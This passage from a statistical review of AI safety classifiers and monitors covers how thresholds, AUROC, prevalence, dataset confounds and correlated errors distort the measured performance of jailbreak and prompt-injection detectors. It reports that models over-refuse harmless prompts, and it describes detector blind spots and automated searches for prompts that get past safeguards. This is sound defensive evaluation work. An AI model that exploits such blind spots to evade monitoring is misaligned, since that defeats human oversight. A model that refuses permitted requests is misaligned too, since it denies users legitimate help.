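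The size of the calibration set wasn't the problem either. When the researchers calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, its false-alarm rate was lower than with the Dolly threshold. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak also made little difference. For MTK and for a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity), part of the cause is that Dolly supplied 300 of their 800 harmless reference examples. New Dolly prompts resemble those examples, so they get low scores, which makes the threshold too low for prompts from other sources.

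Setting the threshold on ToxicChat brought the false-alarm rate back to about 5%, but hit rates usually fell. The hit rates below are averages over twelve families of attack prompts.

| Detector and model | False alarms on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Hit rate, Dolly threshold | Hit rate, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK, Llama 2 | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| MTK, Llama 3 | 11.6% | 93.3% | 74.2% |
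| Linear probe, Llama 2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe, Mistral | 30.4% | 75.4% | 35.0% |
| HiddenDetect, Mistral | 2.6% | 3.7% | 9.4% |

Testing MTK with Llama 2 on these attacks and on Dolly would give a hit rate of 96.5% at about 5% false alarms. Both numbers would be correct, but the combination doesn't hold for any real user population in the study. HiddenDetect with Mistral is the exception, since its Dolly threshold was too strict for real users and recalibration raised its hit rate.

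Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, but the match was not exact. WildChat's harmless labels come from automatic tools, so some prompts counted as false alarms may be harmful. ToxicChat's labels rely much more on human annotators, but its results are similar.

An operator can avoid the transfer problem by calibrating on its own traffic, but that traffic includes harmful prompts. If 2% of the traffic is harmful and all of those prompts score very high, a threshold that flags 5% of all traffic flags only 3.1% of the harmless prompts. The threshold is then higher than the operator's 5% false-alarm limit requires, and it can miss harmful prompts that a lower threshold within the limit would catch.

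### High AUROC with hardly any hits

After recalibration, MTK still ranked most attack families well above harmless prompts, but it missed almost all the attacks in some of those families. The table compares its hit rates with those expected for the same AUROC at a 5% false-alarm rate if the scores of attack and harmless prompts followed normal curves of equal spread.

| Attack family and model | AUROC | Hit rate expected from AUROC | Measured hit rate |
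|---|---|---|---|
| SAA, Llama 2 | 0.942 | 72% | 11.4% |
| SAA, Llama 3 | 0.918 | 63% | 0.2% |
| Zulu, Llama 2 | 0.902 | 57% | 3.4% |
| AutoDAN, Mistral | 0.925 | 65% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN, Llama 2 | 0.969 | 84% | 93.6% |

Each harmful prompt scores higher than some share of the harmless prompts, and AUROC is the average of this share over all the harmful prompts. If every prompt in a harmful family scores higher than exactly 94% of harmless prompts, the family's AUROC is 0.94. A threshold that allows 5% false alarms then misses the whole family, while one that allows 7% catches all of it.

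SAA with Llama 2 is close to this extreme case. As the false-alarm rate rises from 5.4% to 7.6%, the hit rate jumps from 11.4% to 100%. Sampling error in the threshold could therefore determine whether the detector catches nearly all of these prompts or only a small share. The hit rate is much more stable with Llama 3.

The SAA scores probably cluster so tightly because the family's 500 prompts are variations on a single request. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built a second set with 850 different requests. MTK's hit rates on this set were 11.2% with Llama 2 and 0.7% with Llama 3, so the failure wasn't specific to that one request.

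At a false-alarm limit of 1%, no detector that reads internal activity had an average hit rate above 41.6% over the twelve families. The order of detectors can also change with the limit. With Llama 3, MTK has a higher average AUROC than the linear probe (0.962 versus 0.938) and a higher hit rate at the 5% limit (74.2% versus 68.3%), but a lower hit rate at 1% (17.4% versus 41.6%). Tehabsim and colleagues warn against treating their results as a ranking of published detectors, because they had to adapt GradSafe for three of the models and used an adapted version of HiddenDetect. The averages also give a family of 19 prompts the same weight as one of 500.

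MTK's results also depend on which prompts are in its reference bank. Replacing 200 of the bank's harmful prompts with examples resembling SAA raised the SAA hit rate with Llama 3 from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral, the same change lowered the SAA hit rate from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. When the bank was redrawn at random, Mistral's SAA hit rate ranged from 0% to 100%.

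Among 50 runs, the random seeds that MTK's developers released gave the highest average AUROC for three models and the second highest for the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about why, but whatever the reason, someone who rebuilds the detector with a new seed should expect a somewhat lower AUROC because of the same regression to the mean that affects hard prompt sets.

### AUROC as an average over prompt types

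AUROC compares random pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, so it is a weighted average over the types of harmless prompt:

AUROC = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₖAₖ

where w is the share of each type among the harmless prompts and A is the AUROC of the harmful prompts against that type alone. (If the harmful prompts also come in types, the average runs over every combination of a harmful and a harmless type.)

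Suppose a classifier has an AUROC of 0.99 against everyday harmless prompts and 0.70 against hard ones, such as questions about how a poison works. The table also gives its hit rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%, assuming the scores for harmful, everyday and hard prompts are each normally distributed with equal spread.

| Everyday / hard harmless prompts | AUROC | Hit rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
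| 100 / 0 | 0.99 | 95% |
| 95 / 5 | 0.98 | 88% |
| 80 / 20 | 0.93 | 52% |
| 50 / 50 | 0.85 | 29% |
| 20 / 80 | 0.76 | 21% |
| 0 / 100 | 0.70 | 18% |

AUROC falls linearly as the share of hard prompts among the harmless ones grows, but the hit rate drops steeply at first. This is because the highest-scoring harmless prompts determine the threshold, and even a small share of hard prompts can account for most of them. With false alarms limited to 1%, adding enough hard prompts to make up 5% of the harmless set would cut the hit rate from 83% to 45%, while AUROC would fall only from 0.99 to 0.98.

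*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), which tests jailbreak detection from a model's internal signals, reports a similar contrast. With Llama 3.1 8B, the signal separated a standard set of harmful prompts well from UltraChat, which consists mostly of routine requests to an assistant. It separated harmful prompts much less well from JailbreakBench's harmless prompts, which often touch on sensitive subjects. Some of those prompts arguably aren't harmless, since the paper describes the intent of one as close to phishing. The labels may therefore explain part of the weaker separation.

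AUROC is still useful for comparing two classifiers on the same prompts, since the mix is then the same for both. It compares how well they rank those prompts without anyone choosing a threshold, which helps when their thresholds aren't comparable. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tuned some detectors on their own data and ran others at the developers' default settings. They compare false-alarm rates only between detectors set up in the same way, and use AUROC for cautious comparisons between the groups.

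AUROC also helps diagnose a low hit rate. HiddenDetect with Llama 3 has an AUROC of 0.09 on SAA, so these attacks score lower than most harmless prompts and any useful threshold would miss them. MTK has an AUROC of 0.918 on the same attacks and catches almost none of them at a 5% false-alarm limit, but it would catch them at a looser limit. An operator could consider raising the limit for MTK, but HiddenDetect needs a different score. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend keeping AUROC as a secondary measure, alongside the hit rate on each attack family at a strict limit and the false-alarm rate on realistic traffic.

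### Precision when harmful prompts are rare

An operator who reviews flagged prompts, or suspends accounts because of them, also needs to know what share of the flags are correct. This share is called precision. If π is the prevalence, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

precision = πH ÷ [πH + (1 − π)F]

A classifier with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% gives these results:

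| Prevalence | Harmful prompts flagged, per million | Harmless prompts flagged, per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 7.1% (as in ToxicChat) | 63,900 | 9,290 | 87.3% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |

At a prevalence of 0.1%, eleven of every twelve flags from this classifier are false alarms. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09% with the hit rate unchanged. The F1 score, which many papers report, is the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate, so it also depends on prevalence. It falls from 0.94 at 50% prevalence to 0.15 at 0.1%.

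An AI agent that reads emails or web pages can come across planted instructions and follow them instead of its user's. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines detectors that look for signs of this in the record of the agent's actions. Such attacks are probably rare, but in the eleven earlier evaluations that the researchers audited, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

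They trained their own detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions, and set each threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. One detector, a logistic regression on the tools used and simple features such as session length, had an AUROC of 0.879. On test sessions it caught 77.1% of attacks and flagged 19.2% of the other sessions. Attacks make up half of the test set, so its precision there is about 80%. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for every attack caught.

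Precision also depends on the mix of harmless sessions. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of hard ones. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision is 11.7% if all the harmless sessions are ordinary and 3.9% if all are hard. The 7.6% precision applies to the test set's mix, in which 27% of the harmless sessions are hard. Anyone who reports a precision therefore has to state both the attack rate and the kinds of harmless sessions used.

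Monitors with similar AUROCs can also differ widely in precision. Abbasi and colleagues tested a monitor released by Meta that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request. On AgentDojo, another collection of agent runs, the monitor's AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. With the monitor's own decision rule, both versions caught about nine in ten attacks, but the Llama version flagged 17.3% of harmless runs and the Claude version flagged 3.8%. If 2% of runs were attacks, precision would be 9.6% for the Llama version and 32.0% for the Claude version.

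On AgentDrift the order was reversed. The Claude version flagged 31.3% of sessions without an attack, and its precision would be 5.4%, compared with 7.3% for the Llama version. Claude's precision estimate on AgentDojo is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 20% to 59%, because it depends on about 15 false alarms among 392 harmless runs.

These calculations assume that hit and false-alarm rates stay the same as prevalence changes. The 2% figure is also an assumption, since the study did not measure how often agents are hijacked in real use.

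### Recognising the dataset instead of the harm

Test builders often take harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless prompts from another. The two groups then differ in length, formatting, vocabulary and date as well as in harm. This confounding lets a classifier score well by identifying which dataset a prompt came from.

A classifier can have a high AUROC just by identifying which dataset each prompt came from. Suppose a test combines two datasets of equal size, with 90% harmful prompts in the first and 10% in the second. If the classifier gives every prompt from the first dataset a score of 1 and every prompt from the second a score of 0, its AUROC is 0.90, counting ties as half. The AUROC is 0.70 if the shares are 70% and 30%, and 1 if the first dataset contains only harmful prompts and the second only harmless ones.

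A random split into training and test prompts doesn't reveal the problem, because both parts contain the same datasets. Fomin (2026) used a stricter test in *When Benchmarks Lie*, training a classifier on all but one dataset, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for every dataset. The 18 datasets contained 105,000 prompts in total, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, planted instructions and harmless material such as business emails. Most datasets contained only one class.

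Fomin trained linear classifiers on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B. AUROC was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation, which splits the prompts at random, and 0.912 with the leave-one-dataset-out procedure, a difference of 8.4 points. Across four models, the difference ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. The internal activity contained the information needed for the shortcut, since a separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from that activity with 89.1% accuracy and from a processed version of it with 96.6% accuracy.

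Error rates at a fixed threshold varied greatly among the removed datasets. The classifier caught 90.8% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench. Among harmless prompts, it flagged 0.4% of those in Dolly and 17.4% of emails from the energy company Enron. A test that used only Dolly for its harmless prompts would have missed the higher false-alarm rate on the Enron emails.

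The 8.4 points shouldn't all be attributed to dataset recognition. Removing a dataset also removes training examples of one kind of attack, and a classifier that really detects harm would still do worse on attacks unlike any it had seen. Pooling could also contribute. A dataset with only one class has no AUROC, so Fomin combined the scores of classifiers trained on different data. If one classifier tends to give higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC falls even if each ranks prompts well.

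Removing 14 features that seemed specific to particular datasets changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin doesn't claim that those shortcuts cause the gap. Accuracy also fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on a dataset that is half harmful and half harmless, where recognising the dataset doesn't reveal whether a prompt is harmful. The procedure gives a more realistic estimate of performance on prompts from an unfamiliar source, but it can't separate the reasons for the drop.

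The gap is larger for agent detectors. Abbasi and colleagues trained a detector on the words in AgentDojo runs, and it reached an AUROC of 0.996 on user tasks it hadn't seen. The same kind of detector trained on AgentDrift scored 0.520 on AgentDojo, barely better than guessing. Five fixed phrases appear in 99.6% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs and in none of the harmless ones, so searching for those phrases gives an AUROC of 0.998. In AgentDrift, the word "2026" appears in 74% of harmless training sessions but in less than 5% of attacked ones. Both detectors could score highly by learning how the researchers had produced the data.

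The two collections also differ in their tools, their tasks and their definition of a successful attack, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference matters most. But Meta's monitor, which wasn't trained on either collection, reached 0.930 on AgentDojo, so a monitor can recognise the attacks there without having trained on that collection. That figure may be somewhat too high, because Meta had evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo.

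### Harmless prompts that resemble attacks

Testing on harmless prompts that share features with harmful ones can reduce confounding. Shire and Kim did this for prompt-injection detectors, which flag text meant to override an application's instructions. They trained three detectors and tested them on ordinary prompts and on 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as security, system prompts and model behaviour. They took 872 of these harmless prompts from public collections and wrote the other 600.

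The best detector, a fine-tuned language model called DeBERTa, had an F1 score of 0.988 and an AUROC of 0.998 on the ordinary test. It flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts in that test, compared with 31.4% of the public security-related prompts and 48.1% of the handwritten ones. A simple classifier based on word frequencies flagged more of the public prompts (46.2%) than of the handwritten ones (33.2%). Which detector raises fewer false alarms therefore depends on which set of look-alikes is used.

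Label errors can't account for rates this high. Two annotators independently checked whether 200 of the prompts were harmless. They agreed on 199, and the first annotator rejected only three.

Shire and Kim also tried every possible threshold, and no detector achieved an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of the public security-related prompts. The lowest false-alarm rates the detectors could reach at that F1 were between 22.6% and 27.7%. In one training run of DeBERTa, 32.1% of the look-alikes scored 0.9 or more and 62.8% scored 0.1 or less, so moving the threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 would change few verdicts.

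This gap between low and high scores may also explain why DeBERTa's best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 over five training runs while its F1 hardly changed. If ordinary prompts also have scores near 0 or 1, almost any threshold gives about the same F1, and small chance differences between runs determine which threshold is best. The choice of threshold could matter much more for a new kind of prompt with intermediate scores.

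Adding handwritten look-alikes to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on the handwritten test prompts but left most of the false alarms on the public ones. A developer who had tested only on handwritten prompts would have thought the problem was solved. The prompts' source may also have contributed to the original gap, since a language model had paraphrased the harmless training prompts, while the public look-alikes may read more like ordinary user text. Shire and Kim found that a prompt's source had an independent effect, but that wording structured like an attack had a larger one.

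DeBERTa's overall false-alarm rate depends on how many harmless prompts resemble the public look-alikes, so the 31.4% isn't an estimate of false alarms in everyday use. If 2% of an application's harmless prompts resembled the look-alikes and the rest resembled those in the ordinary test, the overall rate would be 1.8%. If the share were 50%, as it might be for an assistant used by security staff, the rate would be 16.3%.

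Pairing harmful and harmless prompts on the same topic makes a harder test, because a classifier can't succeed by recognising the topic. Researchers trained five classifiers on the internal activity of language models, using a broad mix of harmful and harmless prompts, then applied them unchanged to 450 same-topic pairs. AUROC fell from 0.996–0.999 on the broad test to 0.701–0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs.

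At the original thresholds, the classifiers still caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, but they also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. The same classifiers raised few false alarms on XSTest. Many of XSTest's harmless prompts use an alarming word for an innocent subject, whereas the pairs keep the sensitive subject and change what the user wants. A low false-alarm rate on one kind of difficult harmless prompt therefore does not guarantee a low rate on another.

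The harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. These percentages are higher than the AUROCs because both requests in a pair share a topic, so differences between topics cancel out. In the normal model, an AUROC of 0.80 with 90% of pairs in the right order would mean that topic accounts for 57% of the variation in scores within each class. Topic differences don't cancel out in deployment, because a user sends one request without its partner and the threshold has to work for every topic.

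Choosing new thresholds on the pairs helped, but the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was still between 23% and 33%. Other kinds of classifier trained on the same broad data raised fewer false alarms, but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests. Training on labelled same-topic pairs allowed classifiers to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in the three models where the researchers tried it. The models' internal activity therefore contains the information needed to tell them apart. The original classifiers probably didn't use it because topic alone could separate most of their training prompts.

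## What correlations across prompts and models show

Prompts on a sensitive topic tend to get high scores whether or not they are harmful, so topics with a higher hit rate can also have a higher false-alarm rate. Researchers also report that models that refuse more harmful requests refuse more harmless ones. The first correlation between hits and false alarms is across prompts, and the second is across models. Safety papers use four such correlations, each of which measures something different.

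| Correlation | Each data point | The two values | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict correlation | a prompt | two classifiers' verdicts | Do the classifiers flag and miss the same prompts? |
| Pair correlation | a matched pair | hit rate and false-alarm rate, averaged over models or runs | Do topics and wordings that draw flags when harmful also draw them when harmless? |
| Model correlation | a model | its hit rate and false-alarm rate | Do models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones? |
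| Benchmark correlation | a model | its scores on two benchmarks | Would the other benchmark rank the models in the same order? |

### Why the sign can change

The pair correlation and the model correlation can have opposite signs in the same data. In this invented example, three models respond many times to the prompts in three matched pairs. Each cell gives the hit rate, then the false-alarm rate.

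| | Clear pair | Middling pair | Subtle pair | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 90% / 20% | 80% / 30% | 70% / 40% | 80% / 30% |
| Moderate model | 80% / 10% | 70% / 20% | 60% / 30% | 70% / 20% |
| Permissive model | 70% / 0% | 60% / 10% | 50% / 20% | 60% / 10% |
| Pair's average | 80% / 10% | 70% / 20% | 60% / 30% | |

The models' averages have a correlation of +1, because the models differ only in how readily they refuse. The pairs' averages have a correlation of −1, because the pairs differ only in how easy it is to tell the harmful prompt from the harmless one. Pairs with higher hit rates therefore have lower false-alarm rates, but someone who saw only the right-hand column might conclude the opposite.

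Signal detection theory gives a general rule. Since z(hit rate) = d′/2 − c and z(false-alarm rate) = −d′/2 − c, a difference in c moves both z scores the same way, and a difference in d′ moves them in opposite directions. If c and d′ are unrelated, the correlation between the two z scores is

(4 × variance of c − variance of d′) ÷ (4 × variance of c + variance of d′)

which is positive whenever the standard deviation of c is more than half that of d′. Models with a standard deviation of 0.6 in both have a correlation of 0.60. Pairs with a standard deviation of 0.3 in c and 1 in d′ have a correlation of −0.47. The variances for models come from how developers trained them and the variances for pairs come from how someone wrote the prompts, so there is no reason to expect the same sign.

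*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how c can come to vary among models. In one experiment, altering a model's internal activity made it refuse more often. Stronger alterations raised the refusal rates for both harmful and harmless prompts. The gap between the two rates was widest at intermediate strengths and closed as the model came to refuse nearly everything. Models that differ mainly in how far training has pushed them toward refusal would therefore have a positive model correlation.

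### Mixing harmful and harmless prompts

The verdict correlation is easy to inflate. Suppose two classifiers each have a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and their errors are independent among harmful prompts and among harmless ones. Their verdicts will still agree across the whole test set, because both classifiers flag most harmful prompts and pass most harmless ones. If π is the prevalence, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, the covariance of the verdicts is

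π(1 − π)(H₁ − F₁)(H₂ − F₂)

The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance of the verdicts, which is P(1 − P) when a classifier flags a share P of all prompts.

| Prevalence | Share flagged by each classifier | Verdict correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 0.64 |
| 5% | 14.0% | 0.25 |
| 1% | 10.8% | 0.07 |

None of these correlations comes from shared errors. A researcher who found a correlation of 0.64 on a balanced test set might advise against using the two classifiers together, even though their errors are unrelated and each would catch nine in ten of the harmful prompts the other misses.

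Recording each verdict as right or wrong, instead of flagged or not, solves the problem in this example because both kinds of error are equally common, but it doesn't in general. If both classifiers miss 40% of harmful prompts and flag 2% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent within each class, the errors still have a correlation of 0.22 on a balanced set. Shared errors therefore have to be measured within each class, as misses among harmful prompts and false alarms among harmless ones.

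The same applies to groups of models. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) studies how many automated tests a model should have to pass before release. Good models pass most tests and bad ones fail many, so results on any two tests correlate across a mixed group even if the tests share no weakness. Pollanen recommends estimating the correlation separately among acceptable and unacceptable models, which requires labels from some other source.

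### Shared misses and how much a second classifier helps

Within the harmful class, the verdict correlation determines how many prompts get past two classifiers. For yes/no data, statisticians write this correlation as φ. If the classifiers' miss rates are m₁ and m₂, the share of harmful prompts that both miss is

m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If two classifiers each miss 10% of harmful prompts, both miss 1% of them when the correlation between their misses (φ) is 0, 3.7% when φ is 0.3, and 10% when φ is 1. A positive φ makes the second classifier less useful, but the second classifier still helps unless it misses everything the first one misses.

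Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that φ can't reach 1 unless the two miss rates are equal. If m₁ is the lower rate, the ceiling is

√(m₁(1 − m₂) ÷ (m₂(1 − m₁)))

If two classifiers have miss rates of 5% and 40%, the correlation between their misses (φ) can't exceed 0.28. This maximum looks modest, but it means that the weaker classifier misses every prompt the stronger one misses. Similarly, if two classifiers each miss 10% of prompts, φ can't be below −0.11, even if they never miss the same prompt. Comparing φ between pairs of classifiers with different miss rates can therefore be misleading. Dividing φ by its maximum helps, although the share of prompts that both miss is usually easier to interpret.

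Karne measured how much classifiers gain from being combined. Fifteen of the 21 pairs of classifiers missed harmful requests together more often than independent errors would predict. Karne also looked at 344 requests that a chatbot refused in one wording and answered in another. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best single classifier missed 153 of the answered versions. The best pair, which flagged a request if either classifier did, missed 108, but its false-alarm rate was 1.8%. At that rate, the best single classifier missed 116, so most of the improvement came from flagging more prompts. When Karne held the pairs to 1% false alarms, no pair using the either-flags rule beat the best single classifier, and averaging the two scores helped in one of the 21 pairs.

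A positive φ within a class may only mean that some prompts are harder than others. Suppose 20% of harmful prompts are hard, and two classifiers each flag 99% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, with errors that are independent within each group. Each classifier then misses 10.8% of harmful prompts, and φ is 0.40. The share missed by both is 5.0%, compared with 1.2% if their misses were independent across the whole class.

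The 0.40 figure is right for an operator whose traffic has this mix, because those 5% of prompts will get through. A researcher can't use it to find out whether the two designs share a blind spot, since any other classifier with the same rates would give the same result.

Alotaibi and Ahmed built a baseline for that second question. For 100 harmful goals, they ran an automated search for prompts that would get past each of seven safeguards placed around Vicuna. They also ran the search twice with no safeguard. Success in the two unprotected runs was correlated across goals, with a φ of 0.62, because some goals are easier than others. Only five of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a higher φ, by at most 0.026, and the typical confidence interval was 0.34 wide. Adjusting for how easily each goal succeeded without safeguards removed 71% of the association among pairs that didn't include the guard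 classifier. These results give no evidence that any two safeguards share a weakness beyond the difficulty of the goals, though they don't show that the safeguards fail independently.

The search wrote different prompts for different safeguards, so these correlations are across goals. The formula for joint misses requires both classifiers to see the same prompt, and Alotaibi and Ahmed warn against using the correlation across goals in it. Combining separate measurements also predicted false alarms poorly. The individual safeguards' rates implied a false-alarm rate of 60% for all seven together, but the measured rate was 83%. Such predictions may fail partly because safeguards that run in sequence can change the text that later ones receive.

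### Latent and observed correlations

A verdict discards most of the information in a score, so the correlation between verdicts is usually weaker than the correlation between the scores behind them. Pollanen calls the correlation between the underlying scores latent. If two tests have normally distributed scores with a latent correlation of ρ, and half the models pass each test, the pass/fail results have a correlation of

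(2/π) × arcsin ρ

where π is the usual constant. A latent correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.33. The observed value falls further when one result is rare. With the same latent correlation, two classifiers' misses have a φ of 0.25 if each misses 10% of harmful prompts, and 0.12 if each misses 1%. A φ that drops as classifiers improve therefore doesn't mean that their errors have become less related.

Confusing the two can have serious consequences. In Pollanen's main example, 30% of unacceptable models pass any given test, 5% of acceptable models fail it, and there are 100 unacceptable models for each acceptable one. A developer releases only models that pass every test and wants 99% of the models it releases to be acceptable.

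| Latent correlation between tests | Tests needed | Acceptable models that pass them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

When the latent correlation is 0.5, the pass/fail results of the unacceptable models correlate at only 0.32. A developer who mistook a measured 0.32 for the latent correlation would plan for roughly 80 to 100 tests instead of more than 5,000.

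Analysts who have the scores can correlate them directly. If they have only verdicts, they can estimate a tetrachoric correlation, which is the correlation between the underlying scores that would produce the observed table of joint verdicts if those scores were normally distributed. When misses are rare, the estimate depends on very few prompts and on the tails of the assumed distributions.

### Narrow ranges and noisy rates

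Model and benchmark correlations depend on how much the models vary. Suppose two rates have a correlation of 0.70 over all models, and a researcher tests only models whose first rate has 40% of the full standard deviation. If r is the full correlation and u the remaining share of the standard deviation, the correlation in the narrower group is

r′ = ru ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

which is 0.37 here. This effect is known as range restriction. To undo it, an analyst who knows u can calculate

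r = r′ ÷ √(r′² + u²(1 − r′²))

The correction assumes that the relation is a straight line, that the scatter around the line is the same everywhere, and that only the first rate influenced which models the researcher chose. Safety data often violate the first two assumptions, because a hit rate can't exceed 100% and many models have rates close to that limit.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) tracked one measure of harmful answers and one of refusals through many training runs of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The two measures agreed closely only when the training data made the model's safety vary enough between checkpoints. In the other runs, its safety changed little.

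The third assumption fails when people select on both variables at once. In *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, Small (2017) simulated graduate admissions in which performance depended equally on two unrelated traits, such as test scores and research experience. Students admitted with low scores tended to have strong research records, so scores correlated much more weakly with later performance among admitted students than among applicants. With some admission rules the correlation was negative, even though higher scores always improved expected performance.

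Models go through a similar selection before anyone benchmarks them. Suppose hit rates and false-alarm rates are unrelated and vary equally across all the models developers train. If developers release only the half whose hit rates most exceed their false-alarm rates, the two rates will have a correlation of 0.47 among the released models. The release rule would produce this positive correlation because a model with a low hit rate qualifies only if its false-alarm rate is also low.

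Noise weakens correlations too, by an amount that depends on the reliability of each rate:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

If two measures each have a reliability of 0.60, a true correlation of 0.80 between them shrinks to an observed 0.48. Statisticians call this attenuation and correct it by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Range restriction often accompanies attenuation. A rate with a reliability of 0.90 across all models has a reliability of only 0.375 in a group with 40% of the observed standard deviation, because the noise stays the same while the true differences between models are smaller.

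Correcting for attenuation assumes that the errors in the two rates are unrelated, and a shared judge can violate this assumption. If the judge mistakes one model's cautious style for refusal, that model's hit rate and false-alarm rate both rise. Suppose the true rates are unrelated, both reliabilities are 0.60, and half of the error variance is common to the two rates. The observed correlation is then 0.20, and the correction raises it to 0.33, further from the true value of zero. Poorly estimated reliabilities can also produce a corrected correlation above 1, which is impossible. For example, an observed correlation of 0.65 with two estimated reliabilities of 0.60 gives a corrected value of 1.08.

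### Refusing harmful and harmless prompts in OR-Bench

The best-known correlation across models in this literature comes from OR-Bench, for which Cui and colleagues tested 32 models on 600 harmful prompts and the hard subset of harmless ones. The rank correlation between the two refusal rates, which compares only the order of the models, was 0.89, and recalculating it from the published rates gives the same value. The ordinary correlation is 0.79. They conclude that most models simply trade over-refusal for safety. The correlation alone doesn't establish that a model can't refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones.

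Choosing the hard prompts by refusal explains only part of the correlation. Cui and colleagues also published results for 20 of the models on the full set of 80,000 harmless prompts. For those 20, the rank correlation between refusals of harmless prompts and refusals of harmful ones is 0.96 on the hard subset and 0.88 on the full set. The full set also consists of borderline prompts, so neither correlation applies to ordinary requests.

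The choice of models matters more. The 32 models belong to eight families, and models in the same family tend to behave alike. Seven of them, the three Llama 2 models and the four Claude models older than Claude 3.5, refuse at least 87% of the hard harmless prompts and at least 98% of the harmful ones. Without these seven, the rank correlation is 0.78. Among the 11 models that refuse fewer than 20% of the hard harmless prompts, it is only 0.21, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.44 to 0.72. Range restriction would lower the correlation in any case, so the low value isn't evidence that the relation disappears. But OR-Bench's results provide little evidence about whether a trade-off exists among models with few false alarms.

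Comparing individual models gives clearer evidence against the stronger reading. GPT-4 Turbo and the 0125 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo both refuse 12.7% of the hard harmless prompts, but GPT-4 Turbo refuses 96.5% of the harmful ones and GPT-3.5 Turbo refuses 62.1%. Their d′ values on these prompts are about 2.95 and 1.45. Claude 3 Haiku refuses 99.7% of the harmful prompts and 96.2% of the hard harmless ones, while the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet refuses 97.0% and 43.8%. Sonnet's hit rate is less than 3 points lower than Haiku's, and its false-alarm rate is less than half as high.

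The effect of changing a single model also depends on which model is changed. Cui and colleagues added a system prompt that told models to be both helpful and safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo then refused about 35 percentage points more of the harmful prompts and about 55 points more of the harmless ones. Its d′ stayed at about 1.4, so this looks like a pure change of criterion. Mistral Large refused about 20 points more of the harmful prompts but only about 10 points more of the harmless ones. Its d′ rose from about 1.9 to 2.3, so this doesn't look like a change of criterion alone.

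Training experiments provide similar evidence. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compares two training methods that made a model about equally safe on HarmBench. The model refused 53% of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts before training, 66% after one method, and nearly all of them after the other. Much of the larger increase was therefore unnecessary for that level of safety.

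Studies of other groups of models have found very different correlations. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), which generates new test prompts automatically, the rank correlation between safety and over-refusal was 0.836. Qwen 3.5 models, for example, scored 98–99% on safety but complied with only 78–84% of harmless boundary questions. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports almost no relation across 21 models. The correlation between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones was −0.032, whereas a trade-off would make it strongly negative.

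With 21 models, the 95% interval around −0.032 runs from about −0.46 to 0.41. This is compatible with a moderate trade-off, but not with one as strong as in Cui and colleagues' data, where the equivalent correlation is −0.79. Range restriction may explain part of the difference, because harmful compliance varied far less than the rate of refusing harmless prompts, which ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and was near zero for several models. The studies also differ in their models, prompts and judges. Such a correlation depends on which models are tested and can change as developers release new ones.

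### Agreement between benchmarks

Two benchmarks can rank models almost identically and still give very different acceptance rates. Cui and colleagues compared how often seven models accepted the harmful prompts in their benchmark, OR-Bench, and those in AdvBench, an older collection, and found a rank correlation of 0.991. The order was identical apart from one tie. But Llama 3 70B accepted 3.3% of the AdvBench prompts and 21.3% of the OR-Bench prompts, and GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted 12.7% and 37.9%. Someone could use either benchmark to choose the safest of the seven models, but the two benchmarks' estimates of how often a model complies with harmful requests differ by a factor of three to six for these two models.

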